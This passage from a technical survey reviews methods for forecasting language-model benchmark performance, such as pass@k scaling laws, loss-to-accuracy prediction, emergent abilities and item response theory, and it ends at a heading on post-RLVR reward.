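Even a perfect forecast of the mean log success rate would not determine pass@1. The table compares this quantity with the log of the mean success rate, which does determine pass@1.

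| Success rates on two problems | Mean of −log p | −log of mean p | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.05 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 and 0.005 | 3.00 | 1.38 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 and 0.05 | 1.84 | 1.29 | 0.28 |

The first two rows have the same mean log but very different pass@1. Between the second and third rows, the success rate on the harder problem rises tenfold. This changes the mean log a lot but pass@1 only slightly. The two measures are close when the problems are about equally difficult, which is one advantage of forecasting each group separately.

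### Measuring very small success rates

Small models fail most problems so consistently that an ordinary test gives them a score of zero, which makes it hard to fit a curve. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with PassUntil, a method that samples attempts at a problem until r of them succeed, usually one or two. It estimates the success rate as r/K, where K is the number of attempts made. Sampling was capped at 10,000 attempts per problem on HumanEval and 100,000 on the other tasks, so the method can detect success rates as low as about one in 100,000.

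r/K is the maximum likelihood estimate of p, but it is too high on average. If p = 0.01, it averages about 0.047 when sampling stops at the first success and 0.019 when it stops at the second. The actual bias may have been smaller, because the rates the paper prints for two HumanEval problems are all multiples of 1/1,600, which suggests the researchers drew fixed batches of attempts for at least some problems.

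Hu and colleagues derive their scaling law from the loss. Suppose one correct solution is much more likely than any other, and the loss on each of its tokens falls towards zero as a power of the model's size N, with the same exponent for every token. Multiplying the token probabilities then gives

p = exp(−c·N^(−α)).

A plot of log(−log p) against log N is then a straight line. These are strong assumptions, since most problems have many correct solutions, but the line fitted well on three tasks: HumanEval, questions about dates, and identifying films from emoji.

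The researchers trained two series of models, one on code alone and one on code and text. They used the models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the success rate of a 2.4-billion-parameter model, first with one curve per benchmark and then with a separate curve for each problem.

| Task and training data | Actual | One curve per benchmark | One curve per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
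| HumanEval, code and text | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Dates, code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji films, code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's abstract highlights the first forecast, which was off by 0.05% of the true value. That accuracy was probably partly luck, because sampling error alone would usually be larger. The other three problem-by-problem forecasts were off by about 3%, 2% and 19%. The forecasts also did not extrapolate far, because the largest model in the fit had used about 40% of the target's training compute.

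The small models solved some HumanEval problems too rarely to fit a curve. For these, Hu and colleagues used the loss on the reference solution. They worked out how loss related to success rate on easier problems, predicted the larger model's loss on each hard problem, and converted it to a success rate. They stress that loss can't replace sampling, because the relationship between loss and success rate has to be measured first. Problems with the same loss also had different success rates.

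The law failed on eight tasks that ask a model to follow an unusual pattern from a few examples, such as rewriting dates in an odd format. On five of them, success rose faster with size than the formula allows, so a forecast from small models would have been too low. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, even in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues prove that a chain of reasoning steps, each following the law, can't produce this acceleration, because the slowest-improving step eventually limits the whole chain. Acceleration can occur if a model has several ways to solve a problem and the fastest-improving one becomes dominant. That explanation fits the curves, but the researchers did not look for such mechanisms inside the models.

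### Three laws for pass@k

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of how pass@k itself changes during pretraining. Schaeffer and colleagues tested Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints per size, on 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH. They chose Pythia, which dates from 2023, because they found no other public model family with enough checkpoints, a wide enough range of compute and a known number of training tokens for each checkpoint.

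Each checkpoint made at least 16,384 attempts per problem at a temperature of 1, then continued until it had ten successes or had made 32,768 attempts. The total across the two benchmarks was about 900 million attempts. The paper estimates that the GSM8K half cost more than $112,000, but its calculation uses 320,000 attempts per problem, roughly ten times the maximum. Based on the paper's own total of about 500 million attempts for GSM8K, the cost was more likely near $20,000.

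The first law predicts pass@k from compute:

−log(pass@k) = E + A·C^(−α).

The researchers fit E, A and α separately for each k. Unlike OpenAI, they average the success rates before taking the log, so a problem that a model never solves can stay in the data. E is the part of −log(pass@k) that remains no matter how much compute is used, so pass@k can't rise above e^(−E). The exponent α determines how quickly the rest shrinks as compute grows.

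On GSM8K, E falls from about 2 at k = 1 to almost zero by k = 100, while α rises from about 0.12 at k = 1 to 0.38 at k = 10,000. The table shows what these constants imply for two example starting points.

| | Starting score | 10 times the compute | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 2.0% | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| pass@10,000 | 50% | 75% | 88% |

On MATH, the exponent reaches about 0.58 at k = 10,000, but a floor of about 0.45 remains. Schaeffer and colleagues take this as a sign that MATH is the harder benchmark. The floors on MATH and GSM8K are better read as descriptions of Pythia at one sampling temperature, because they can't be fixed properties of the problems. The MATH floor implies that pass@10,000 never exceeds 64%, yet the curves fitted to the earlier Pythia attempts by Brown and colleagues, at a temperature of 0.6, imply about 87% for the largest model. The GSM8K floor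 of 2 implies a maximum pass@1 of 14%, but GPT-4 scored 92% in 2023, though its pretraining data included some of the GSM8K training problems.

Using a single temperature could also exaggerate how much the fitted constants depend on k. A temperature of 1 is probably too high for the best pass@1, so the pass@1 curves may understate how well the same models could do with one attempt at a lower temperature.

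### How far ahead the compute law works

To test the forecasts, the researchers held out the checkpoint that used the most compute, the 12-billion-parameter model after 300 billion tokens. They fitted the law to checkpoints below a compute limit, predicted the held-out result, and repeated this with higher limits. On GSM8K, forecasts of pass@1 and pass@100 became reliable once the fit included checkpoints with at least about 1% of the target's compute. For pass@10,000, the fit needed checkpoints with at least about 3%.

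For k = 1 and k = 100, the error in −log(pass@k) levelled off at about 10%. The corresponding error in the pass rate depends on how high the rate is.

| True pass rate | Forecast if −log is 10% too high | Forecast if −log is 10% too low |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.20% |
| 5% | 3.7% | 6.7% |
| 80% | 78% | 82% |

A developer could plan around the 80% forecast, but the forecast for a rare success could be off by a factor of two. At k = 10,000 the relative error was larger, levelling off below 100%, but it matters less because pass@10,000 on GSM8K is already high. If the true rate were 90%, even a 50% error would put the forecast between 85% and 95%.

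These forecasts cover a shorter range than OpenAI's, but the two aren't directly comparable. OpenAI trained small models specifically to make its forecasts, excluded the hardest problems and forecast each difficulty group separately. Schaeffer and colleagues used checkpoints from the middle of longer training runs. These can be worse than models whose training was planned to end at that point, because developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, towards the end of a run. Hu and colleagues found that models did best when this schedule ended at the same time as training.

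### Splitting compute into parameters and tokens

Compute alone does not fully describe a checkpoint. A 12-billion-parameter model that has seen 3 billion tokens has used about as much compute as a 1-billion-parameter model that has seen 36 billion, but the two may differ greatly in ability. The second law therefore treats the number of parameters N and training tokens D separately, like the Hoffmann formula for loss:

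−log(pass@k) = E + A/N^β + B/D^γ.

This law fitted the GSM8K results more closely, but its forecast for the largest model was only slightly better at low k and no better at high k. The law's floor at k = 1 was 3.87, which implies a maximum pass@1 of 2%, compared with 14% under the compute law. Two reasonable formulas fitted to the same data give very different limits, which is another reason not to take the floors literally.

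Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the first law follows from the second if developers always divide compute between parameters and tokens in the best way. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D. At the best division, a small percentage increase in N helps exactly as much as the same percentage increase in D, so β·A/N^β = γ·B/D^γ. Both terms then shrink together as compute grows, with the exponent

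α = βγ/(β + γ).

If β and γ are both 0.6, for example, α is 0.3, and the best N and D both grow as the square root of compute. A model with twice the best number of parameters and half the tokens performs about as well as one with the best division and 75% of the compute. With ten times the parameters and a tenth of the tokens, that figure drops to about 8%.

### Forecasting from the reference solution

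The third law replaces compute with the reference solution likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the worked solution supplied with each problem. If G is the average of this probability over the benchmark, the law is

−log(pass@k) = E + A·(−log G)^κ.

On GSM8K, it fitted more closely than the compute law, and its constants were nearly the same whether it was fitted to the full data or only to models with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. But its forecasts were no more accurate overall than the other laws'. They were slightly better at small k and slightly worse at large k. On MATH, the exponent κ was stable over only about two orders of magnitude, compared with three for the compute law's exponent. The researchers don't know why the benchmarks differ.

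The law also needs the target model's own reference likelihood. To forecast pass@k before training, a developer would have to predict that likelihood first, which adds a source of error, and Schaeffer and colleagues describe no such step. The law could be more useful for a model that already exists, because calculating the likelihood of 128 reference solutions takes very little compute, while measuring pass@10,000 as Schaeffer and colleagues did takes at least two million attempts.

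G and cross-entropy loss both use the probability of existing text, but they are very different. The formula for G averages probabilities, not log probabilities, although the paper's prose calls G an average log-likelihood. Suppose a benchmark has two reference solutions of 100 tokens each, with log probabilities of −20 and −100. If training raises the second to −40, the average loss halves, from 0.6 to 0.3 nats per token. But −log G stays at 20.7, because the first solution is still far more probable. G therefore depends almost entirely on the few solutions to which the model assigns the highest probability, which are often the shortest.

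*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) uses a measure much closer to the loss. It scores the reference solutions of HumanEval, GSM8K and MBPP by their average negative log-likelihood, divided by their length in bytes. A good forecast from G would not show that this measure or pretraining loss predicts pass@k equally well.

It is also unclear why G predicts pass@k, since a model can solve a problem in many ways that look nothing like the reference. Models that assign high probability to the reference may also tend to assign high probability to other correct solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the relationship would hold if developers optimised for G. Training on text that imitates the reference solutions could raise G by teaching the model their style, without making correct answers much more common.

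### Evidence from newer models

The closest test on newer models comes from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, a mixture of web text, code and mathematical reasoning. Unlike the Pythia study, theirs used complete training runs designed for fitting scaling laws. For pass@k on HumanEval, they fitted a single formula in both compute and k:

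log(−log(pass@k)) = a + b·log C + c·log k + d·log C·log k.

The last term lets the benefit of extra attempts grow with compute, which agrees with the larger exponents that Schaeffer and colleagues found at higher k. The formula has no floor because Krajewski and colleagues assume that unlimited compute would give perfect accuracy on a benchmark without faulty problems.

They fitted the formula to models trained with less than 6 × 10^21 operations and to values of k up to 32, then tested it on the remaining results. Its predictions were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, or about 8% of the true pass rate. This error is not comparable with the 10% in the Pythia study, which refers to −log(pass@k). The forecasts also covered a much shorter range, since the largest models used at most 6.7 times the compute limit for the fit. Some of the test results may come from the smaller models used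 in the fit, at values of k above 32, and these are easier to predict than results for a new model.

The experiments also show that such forecasts depend on the training data. Models trained only on C4, a collection of web text, performed at chance level on the code and mathematics benchmarks, although their accuracy on several general benchmarks still followed a power law. A formula fitted to one data mixture could therefore badly mispredict the performance of a model trained on another, even with the same compute. Similar errors could follow from changes in architecture or later training, including RLVR, which Krajewski and colleagues did not test.

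A reliable formula for pass@k could also change how developers choose a model's size. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* considered only the compute used in training, but a model that makes many attempts per problem also uses a lot of compute when it runs. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) chooses the number of parameters, training tokens and attempts together, under separate budgets for training and use. It concludes that it is better to train a smaller model on more data than the usual rule recommends.

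The laws above show why this can work. Suppose β and γ are both 0.6, there is no floor, and a developer halves the number of parameters and doubles the training tokens. Training compute stays the same, but −log(pass@k) rises by about 9% because the split between parameters and tokens is no longer optimal. Each attempt now takes about half as much compute, so the same inference budget allows twice as many attempts. If −log(pass@k) falls as k^(−0.3), doubling the attempts lowers it by about 19%, which more than offsets the increase.

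## Studies across benchmarks: predicting reasoning accuracy from pretraining loss

Most published forecasts of benchmark performance are for accuracy with one answer per question, not pass@k. The usual method is to predict the loss first and then estimate accuracy from it, because developers can extrapolate loss more reliably than accuracy. This works only if accuracy follows loss closely, and studies across many benchmarks disagree about how often it does.

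### The two-step forecast

The first step predicts a large model's loss from its training compute, and the second converts this loss into accuracy. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, give the standard formulas as

L = α·C^(−β) + γ

accuracy = a·σ(b·(L − l)) + c,

where C is compute, L is loss and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Researchers fit the other constants to smaller models. Accuracy rises as loss falls, so b is negative. On a multiple-choice test, accuracy starts at the chance level c, climbs most steeply around the loss l, and levels off at a + c.

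The loss in these formulas is often measured on the benchmark's correct answers rather than on general text. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this with model ladders, series of small models whose results are used to predict a larger model's. Meta did something similar for Llama 3, its 2024 family of open models. According to Krajewski and colleagues, Meta related compute to the loss on the correct option of multiple-choice questions, then fitted a sigmoid from that loss to accuracy.

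Either step can fail, and both failed in a test on GSM8K. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) used Delphi, a series of base models with 447 million to 25 billion parameters. The largest, trained with 10^23 operations, solved 25.9% of the problems, while every model trained with less than 10^22 operations solved at most 2%. They measured loss as the average negative log probability of the worked solutions, in bits per byte of text.

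Fitting both steps to the smaller Delphi models gave a forecast near zero for the largest, which was 16 to 24 percentage points too low, depending on the number of models in the fit. The error came from the second step, because a sigmoid fitted only to scores near zero can't show the loss at which accuracy will start to rise.

They then added 11 stronger base models from outside the series, as Will Held had done in an earlier forecast for Delphi. These models covered the rising part of the curve, so the second step now fitted well. But when the fit left out several of the larger Delphi models, the predicted loss was slightly wrong, and this small error made the accuracy forecast unreliable. For example, if accuracy is σ(−40(L − 0.5)) and the true loss is 0.526, accuracy is 26%. A predicted loss 2% too high gives a forecast of 19%, and one 2% too low gives 35%. A developer training the most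 capable model yet also can't add stronger models to the fit, because none exist.

### The dispute over sudden gains

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues drew attention to this pattern. On some tasks, models below a certain size performed no better than chance, while larger ones did much better. The researchers called such abilities emergent and argued that they could not be predicted from the results of smaller models.

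A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. An all-or-nothing score gives no credit for a partly correct answer. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, its chance of getting a ten-digit number exactly right rises from 0.1% to 11% and then to 60%. A small test set can exaggerate the jump further, because a model that rarely succeeds may score zero on it.

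In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues renewed the argument that sudden jumps in performance are real. They plotted performance against pretraining loss instead of model size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, and the threshold remained when they switched to smoother metrics.

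There is strong evidence that models improve gradually on GSM8K long before their ordinary scores rise above zero. Van Adrichem and colleagues made the benchmark easier by showing each Delphi model the worked solution with a random half of its words hidden and the final answer removed. Every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 operations then scored above 7%, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones.

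Wei and colleagues were still right about the practical problem. Someone who needs a correct answer gains nothing from a solution that is right in most of its steps, and the ordinary scores of the small Delphi models did not usefully predict how the largest would perform. Finer measurement also doesn't make every task predictable, as Hu and colleagues found with their unusual-pattern tasks.

The loss threshold describes where accuracy began to rise in models already trained. It is less useful for forecasting, because a developer whose models all have losses above the threshold can't tell where it lies. The threshold also depends on the training data and on the text used to measure the loss, so a value measured in one family of models may not apply to another.

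### How wrong options weaken the trend

A later study by the same three researchers and several colleagues found a limit to the remedy in the 2023 paper. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested five families of models with up to 13 billion parameters on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. On these benchmarks, the evaluator calculates the probability that the model gives to each option as a continuation of the question and counts the most probable option as the model's choice, so the model doesn't have to write an answer.

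The calculation goes through four quantities:

1. The log probability of the correct option.
2. Its probability, which is the exponential of the first quantity.
3. Its share of the total probability of the available options.
4. Accuracy, which is 1 if this share is the largest and 0 otherwise.

For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how strongly each quantity correlated with compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability had a correlation above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions. Taking the exponential didn't change the rank correlations, because it keeps the models in the same order. Dividing by the total probability of the available options reduced the percentage of questions with a correlation above 0.75 to about 40%, and converting these shares to accuracy reduced it further. The other benchmarks followed a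 similar pattern.

The third step adds the probabilities of the wrong options, which also change with scale. If the correct one of four options has a probability of 0.4, the model answers correctly when the other three share the remaining 0.6 equally, but incorrectly when one of them gets all of it. The table shows how this can hide steady progress on a question with one tempting wrong option.

| Model | Probability of correct option | Probability of tempting option | Probability of each other option | Correct option's share | Accuracy |
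|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Medium | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Large | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 1 |

The probability of the correct option doubles with each increase in model size, but accuracy falls and then recovers. Someone who extrapolated the loss on correct options would have predicted that loss perfectly but missed the drop in accuracy.

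Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these effects don't cancel out in a benchmark average. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes accuracy only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct option, so gains and losses need not balance. But they calculated correlations for individual questions and didn't measure how much of the unpredictability remains in the average. As a possible solution, they suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. The correct and wrong options tended to gain probability together, but for a given probability of the correct option, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

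The Brier score, a smoother metric, did little to help. It adds up the squared differences between each option's share of the probability and the right answer, so it already includes the wrong options. This also complicates the argument for loss thresholds, because a Brier score can stay flat while the probability of the correct option rises steadily, if the wrong options gain probability just as fast.

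Pass@k on open-ended problems depends less on which wrong answers a model gives. If 40% of a model's sampled responses are correct, pass@1 is 0.4 whether the failures all reach the same wrong answer or a hundred different ones. The multiple-choice mechanism therefore can't explain why pass@k is hard to forecast on these problems. Which wrong answers the model gives does affect majority voting, because wrong responses can outvote the correct ones if they agree.

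### How often a simple law fits

To find out how common regular trends are, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed results on 46 tasks that Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues had published in 2024. They looked for a relationship of the form

performance = a·e^(cL) + b,

where L is the loss on a validation text, which is text kept out of training. With a suitable c, plotting performance against e^(cL) gives a straight line, which is easy to extrapolate.

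Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) fitted such a line closely. On the other 28, performance got worse as the models improved, changed direction, varied too much to show a clear curve, showed no trend, or rose suddenly.

This percentage describes one collection of tasks and models, so it doesn't give the probability that a new benchmark will be predictable. The tasks classed as irregular also include those with a sudden, S-shaped rise, although the sigmoid in the two-step method could fit them once some models had reached the rising part. Gadre and colleagues had reported clearer trends in the average over many tasks than in single tasks. A forecast of average performance could therefore be sound even if forecasts for most of the individual tasks are not.

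Lourie and colleagues also show that the choice of validation text can change the result. They compared models trained on C4, a text collection, with models trained on another collection, RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test that asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, both groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4. When loss was measured on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models did much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, the RedPajama models were ahead when loss was measured on C4, and the C4 models were ahead when it was measured on code.

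A likely reason is that RedPajama contains much more code than C4. A model trained mostly on web text has to be quite capable before it reaches a low loss on code, so at equal code loss it may model ordinary English better. The order of the two groups then depends on the validation text as well as on what the models can do.

The format of the task can matter as much. Ten of the tasks also appeared in DataDecide, a separate study of pretraining data by Magnusson, Tai and colleagues. Lourie and colleagues measured the loss of 200 DataDecide checkpoints on C4 to put both sets of results on the same axis. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy changed direction as loss fell in the first study but followed a clean curve in DataDecide. The first study used fewer answer choices, and the prompts and models also differed in other ways. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy showed a trend in the first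 study but not in DataDecide, because the losses of the DataDecide models covered too narrow a range. Lourie and colleagues left out a third task, SIQA, because the software used in the first study contained wrong answer labels.

### Keeping the training data fixed

The best defence of loss as a predictor is that these comparisons mix models trained on different data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints to find out which design choices affect the relationship. They plotted each checkpoint's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and fitted the curve

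L_test = K·(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test,

where the two E terms are the lowest losses that training on a given dataset can reach, and K and κ are constants.

Models trained on the same data fell close to the same curve, whatever their size or optimiser settings. This included Mamba models, which replace the transformer's attention mechanism with a running summary of the text. Changing the tokeniser usually moved the curve only slightly, while changing the training data moved it substantially. Even removing duplicates from a dataset had a visible effect.

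This fits the reversals between C4 and RedPajama, but it covers only the first part of the chain from loss to accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues predict the loss on correct answers, which Schaeffer and colleagues also found to be predictable. Prediction becomes harder when the calculation includes the wrong options. One Mamba model never did better than chance on ARC Challenge, yet its loss on the correct answers followed the fitted curve as well there as on other tasks.

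In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) generalise the finding into a principle they call the perplexity-capability correspondence, under which models trained on the same data have the same capabilities whenever their losses are equal. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss.) They mostly assume this, citing *LLMs on the Line*, but they check it once by comparing two transformer designs that place their normalisation layers differently, with up to 134 million parameters. On ARC Easy and a few other tasks simple enough for such models, accuracy followed the same trend in loss for both designs.

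*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports similar evidence from models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. Some had trained on the same text several times and others on paraphrases of it. On every task, accuracy followed a single curve in validation loss. However, van Adrichem and colleagues cite several studies in which a lower pretraining loss did not reliably improve task performance.

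Models this small can rarely solve multi-step problems, so the two experiments are weak evidence about reasoning. They do support using loss to choose between two designs that will train on the same data. If equal loss means equal capability, a developer can pick the design that reaches a given loss with less compute, without knowing what accuracy to expect at that loss.

This also explains how Lourie and Cho could write both *Small-Scale Experiments* and the paper with the 39% figure. A relationship can be the same for every model trained on one dataset and still be impossible to extrapolate. The paper acknowledges that the principle doesn't help choose the training data. This is a serious limitation for reasoning, because adding mathematics and code can change performance far more than one would expect from the loss on web text.

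### Predicting accuracy directly from compute

Another response is to drop the loss from the forecast. Krajewski and colleagues fitted accuracy Q directly to compute with

−log Q = A·C^(−α),

which is their pass@k formula with k = 1. On multiple-choice tests they first rescaled accuracy so that chance became 0 and a perfect score stayed at 1. They report that this extrapolated better than the two-step method, in which the errors of both steps combine.

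They used the same compute limit for the fit as in their pass@k forecasts, so the range was again short. Across 12 benchmarks, the forecasts were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. The error was 1.7 points on HumanEval's pass@1 and 5.6 points on GSM8K, the largest of the 12. A more flexible formula with a bend in the curve had an even larger error on GSM8K, 8.1 points.

These forecasts are useful for models with up to 17 billion parameters, and both GSM8K and HumanEval require a model to write out a solution. But the fit excluded every result less than 5 points above chance because low scores were too noisy, so the method can't forecast a benchmark that all the smaller models fail. The two-step forecast for Delphi also failed in that situation.

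van Adrichem and colleagues designed their hints for that situation. Besides hiding words in the worked solution, they tried showing only its first part, and they tried adding the predictions of a stronger teacher model to those of the model under test at every token. In each case they varied the amount of help, H, and fitted one formula to all the results:

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B)·σ(u·log C + v·H + w)).

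F is a floor for models that only guess, A and B are the upper and lower limits of the sigmoid, and u, v and w are constants. The formula treats hints and compute as interchangeable, so the effect of hints on small models shows how far more compute would move them along the same curve. Setting H to zero gives a forecast for the ordinary benchmark.

With the teacher, a fit to Delphi models trained with at most 10^20 operations predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points. That model used a thousand times as much compute and scored 25.9%. A sigmoid fitted to the same smaller models' ordinary scores gave a prediction 13 points too low. The researchers also tested the two kinds of partial solution on several families of instruction-trained models, using AIME and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions. Across all families and benchmarks, hints reduced the median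 prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

This is the strongest result on multi-step reasoning among the alternatives to the two-step method, but it is less reliable than it appears from the median. For Delphi, forecasts from one kind of partial solution were well below the true score over long ranges and those from the other kind were well above it, so their average was accurate partly because the errors cancelled. The teacher method needed several training runs at most compute budgets. With one run at each, its average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Delphi was also the only series in the study that its developers had trained with a single recipe to measure scaling.

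van Adrichem and colleagues also used pass@k as a form of help, counting each doubling of k as one unit of H. This generally gave better forecasts than ordinary scores alone, though worse ones than partial solutions. They prove that help is useless for forecasting if a model's score with help depends only on its score without it. Revealing the final answer on a random share of questions has this defect, because all models that score zero without help then get the same score with it. Pass@k avoids it, because two models with the same pass@1 can have different difficulty distributions.

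### Modelling individual questions

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, separates the ability of the person taking a test from the difficulty of its questions. Truong and colleagues apply it to language models. If model i has ability θ_i, and question j has difficulty z_j and discrimination d_j, the probability of a correct answer is

p_ij = σ(d_j·(θ_i − z_j)).

The discrimination determines how sharply the probability rises with ability. The researchers estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every question once, from existing models. They can then estimate a new model's ability from its answers to a small selection of questions. In their data, ability rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so they could extrapolate ability and average the predicted probabilities over the benchmark.

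Truong and colleagues tested the method on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, using 6,612 checkpoints of the DataDecide models, which range from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They used 50 questions per benchmark to predict which of two training datasets would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model. On ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the method did about as well as a two-step forecast based on the probability of the correct option. It did better than that forecast on four other benchmarks. On BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande there was no useful trend, which they attribute to questions too similar in difficulty to distinguish between models.

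None of these benchmarks requires a written solution. A smaller experiment did include competition mathematics, with 12 models and 120 questions from four benchmarks, including AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. It used 50 attempts per question to forecast pass@k at larger k, by putting the predicted p_ij into the usual formula.

Suppose a benchmark has two questions with a discrimination of 1 and difficulties of 0 and 4. A model with ability 0 has success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.018, which gives a pass@1 of 0.26 and a pass@100 of 0.92. Raising its ability to 1 increases pass@1 to 0.39 and pass@100 to 0.996.

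For nearly every combination of model and benchmark, the forecasts were closer than the traditional method's to the values measured from 2,500 attempts. But the traditional method was the plug-in formula, which underestimates pass@k on average, so an unbiased or beta-binomial estimate would have been a harder test. The researchers also removed questions with extremely low success rates, which matter most when k is large. They estimated each existing model's ability from its own attempts, so the experiment didn't test whether training compute or loss can predict pass@k.

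If discrimination is positive, the model also can't describe two language models whose pass@k curves cross, because the one with higher ability has a higher success probability on every question and therefore a higher pass@k at every k. Van Adrichem and colleagues found evidence that the order does change in practice. They ranked seven models that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on HLE by average accuracy and by pass@k, then compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. τ fell from 0.62 at k = 5 to 0.05 at k = 50. But on AIME, seven models with similarly low scores kept the same order up to k = 50.

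### Choosing which tokens to count

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested loss on worked solutions directly by ranking the same two groups of models by that loss alone. The ranking's agreement with the models' true order of accuracy was 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 on HLE. These comparisons were difficult because the models came from different families and were less than 1.5 percentage points apart. But a substitute for sampling that needs little compute would be most useful for such comparisons, since telling these models apart by sampling takes many attempts.

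Pretraining loss can agree poorly with reasoning accuracy partly because most tokens in a solution are routine wording. In a 100-token solution, for example, five tokens might determine whether the reasoning is right.

| | Loss on each routine token | Loss on each key token | Average loss | Probability of all five key tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.485 | 0.37 |
| Model B | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.455 | 0.0006 |

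Model B has the lower average loss because it predicts the wording better, but it almost never gets the reasoning right. Model A would have the lower loss if only the key tokens were counted. Koh, Suk and colleagues use a related idea in rBridge (2025), a method for predicting the reasoning performance of large models from small ones. rBridge measures a small model's loss on a reasoning trace, giving more weight to the tokens that matter for the task.

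A developer still has to convert the weighted loss into accuracy, and if all their models score zero, they face the same difficulty as in the second step of the Delphi forecast. Ranking models by weighted loss may be enough to choose between training datasets. Even then, a model could have a high weighted loss because it assigns more probability to a different but equally valid solution than to the one in the trace.

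## Experiments that follow models from pretraining through reinforcement learning

Most reasoning models go through supervised fine-tuning and RLVR after pretraining, so measuring the base model is useful mainly if it predicts performance after these later stages. The two obvious candidates are pretraining loss, which takes little compute to measure, and pass@k, which takes many attempts at every problem. Several recent experiments followed models through all of these stages and show how well each measurement predicts later performance.

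### A chess model trained from scratch

Chess makes such an experiment practical because small models can learn to play it, human games are plentiful, and a program can check every move exactly. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on games from Lichess, a public chess website. Each move takes four tokens, and the vocabulary has only 81 tokens.

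The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 33,000 puzzles. For each puzzle, one of the pretrained models generated possible continuations of the game. The training text listed these continuations as a reasoning trace and then gave the best one as the answer. In the last stage, RLVR, a model earned a reward only if it played every move of the solution correctly.

The RLVR experiments used four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, and started from several pretraining checkpoints of each. This gave 36 combinations of pretraining and RLVR, all with the same fine-tuning data and RLVR recipe. The test set has 1,480 puzzles at five levels of difficulty, but the models rarely solved the hardest level, so most results leave it out.

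After fine-tuning, pass@k followed an exponential curve in pretraining loss, measured on human games kept out of training. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in scores that the curve explains. A rank correlation of −1 would mean a model with lower loss always scored higher. The last two columns give the scores on the fitted curves at two example losses.

| | R² | Rank correlation with loss | Implied score at loss 0.60 | Implied score at loss 0.50 |
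|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.77 | −0.93 | 10% | 23% |
| pass@4 | 0.84 | −0.94 | 23% | 46% |
| pass@8 | 0.87 | −0.95 | 32% | 57% |
| pass@16 | 0.89 | −0.95 | 40% | 66% |

Shen and colleagues don't explain why the fit tightens as k grows. The rank correlation hardly changes, so loss predicts the models' ranking about equally well at every k. The main change is that the scores follow the curve more closely.

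A likely cause is that pass@1 also depends on how reliably a model picks the right continuation after listing it, and the fine-tuning taught this unevenly. Models trained on reasoning traces had lower pass@1 than models trained on the answers alone, perhaps because answers made up only a small part of the training text. The researchers also failed to apply an intended adjustment for longer texts, which hurt the smaller models most. Such problems lower pass@1 much more than pass@16. If poor selection halves a model's pass@1 on a puzzle from 0.4 to 0.2, its pass@16 falls only from nearly 1 to 0.97.

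### Predicting the reward after RLVR

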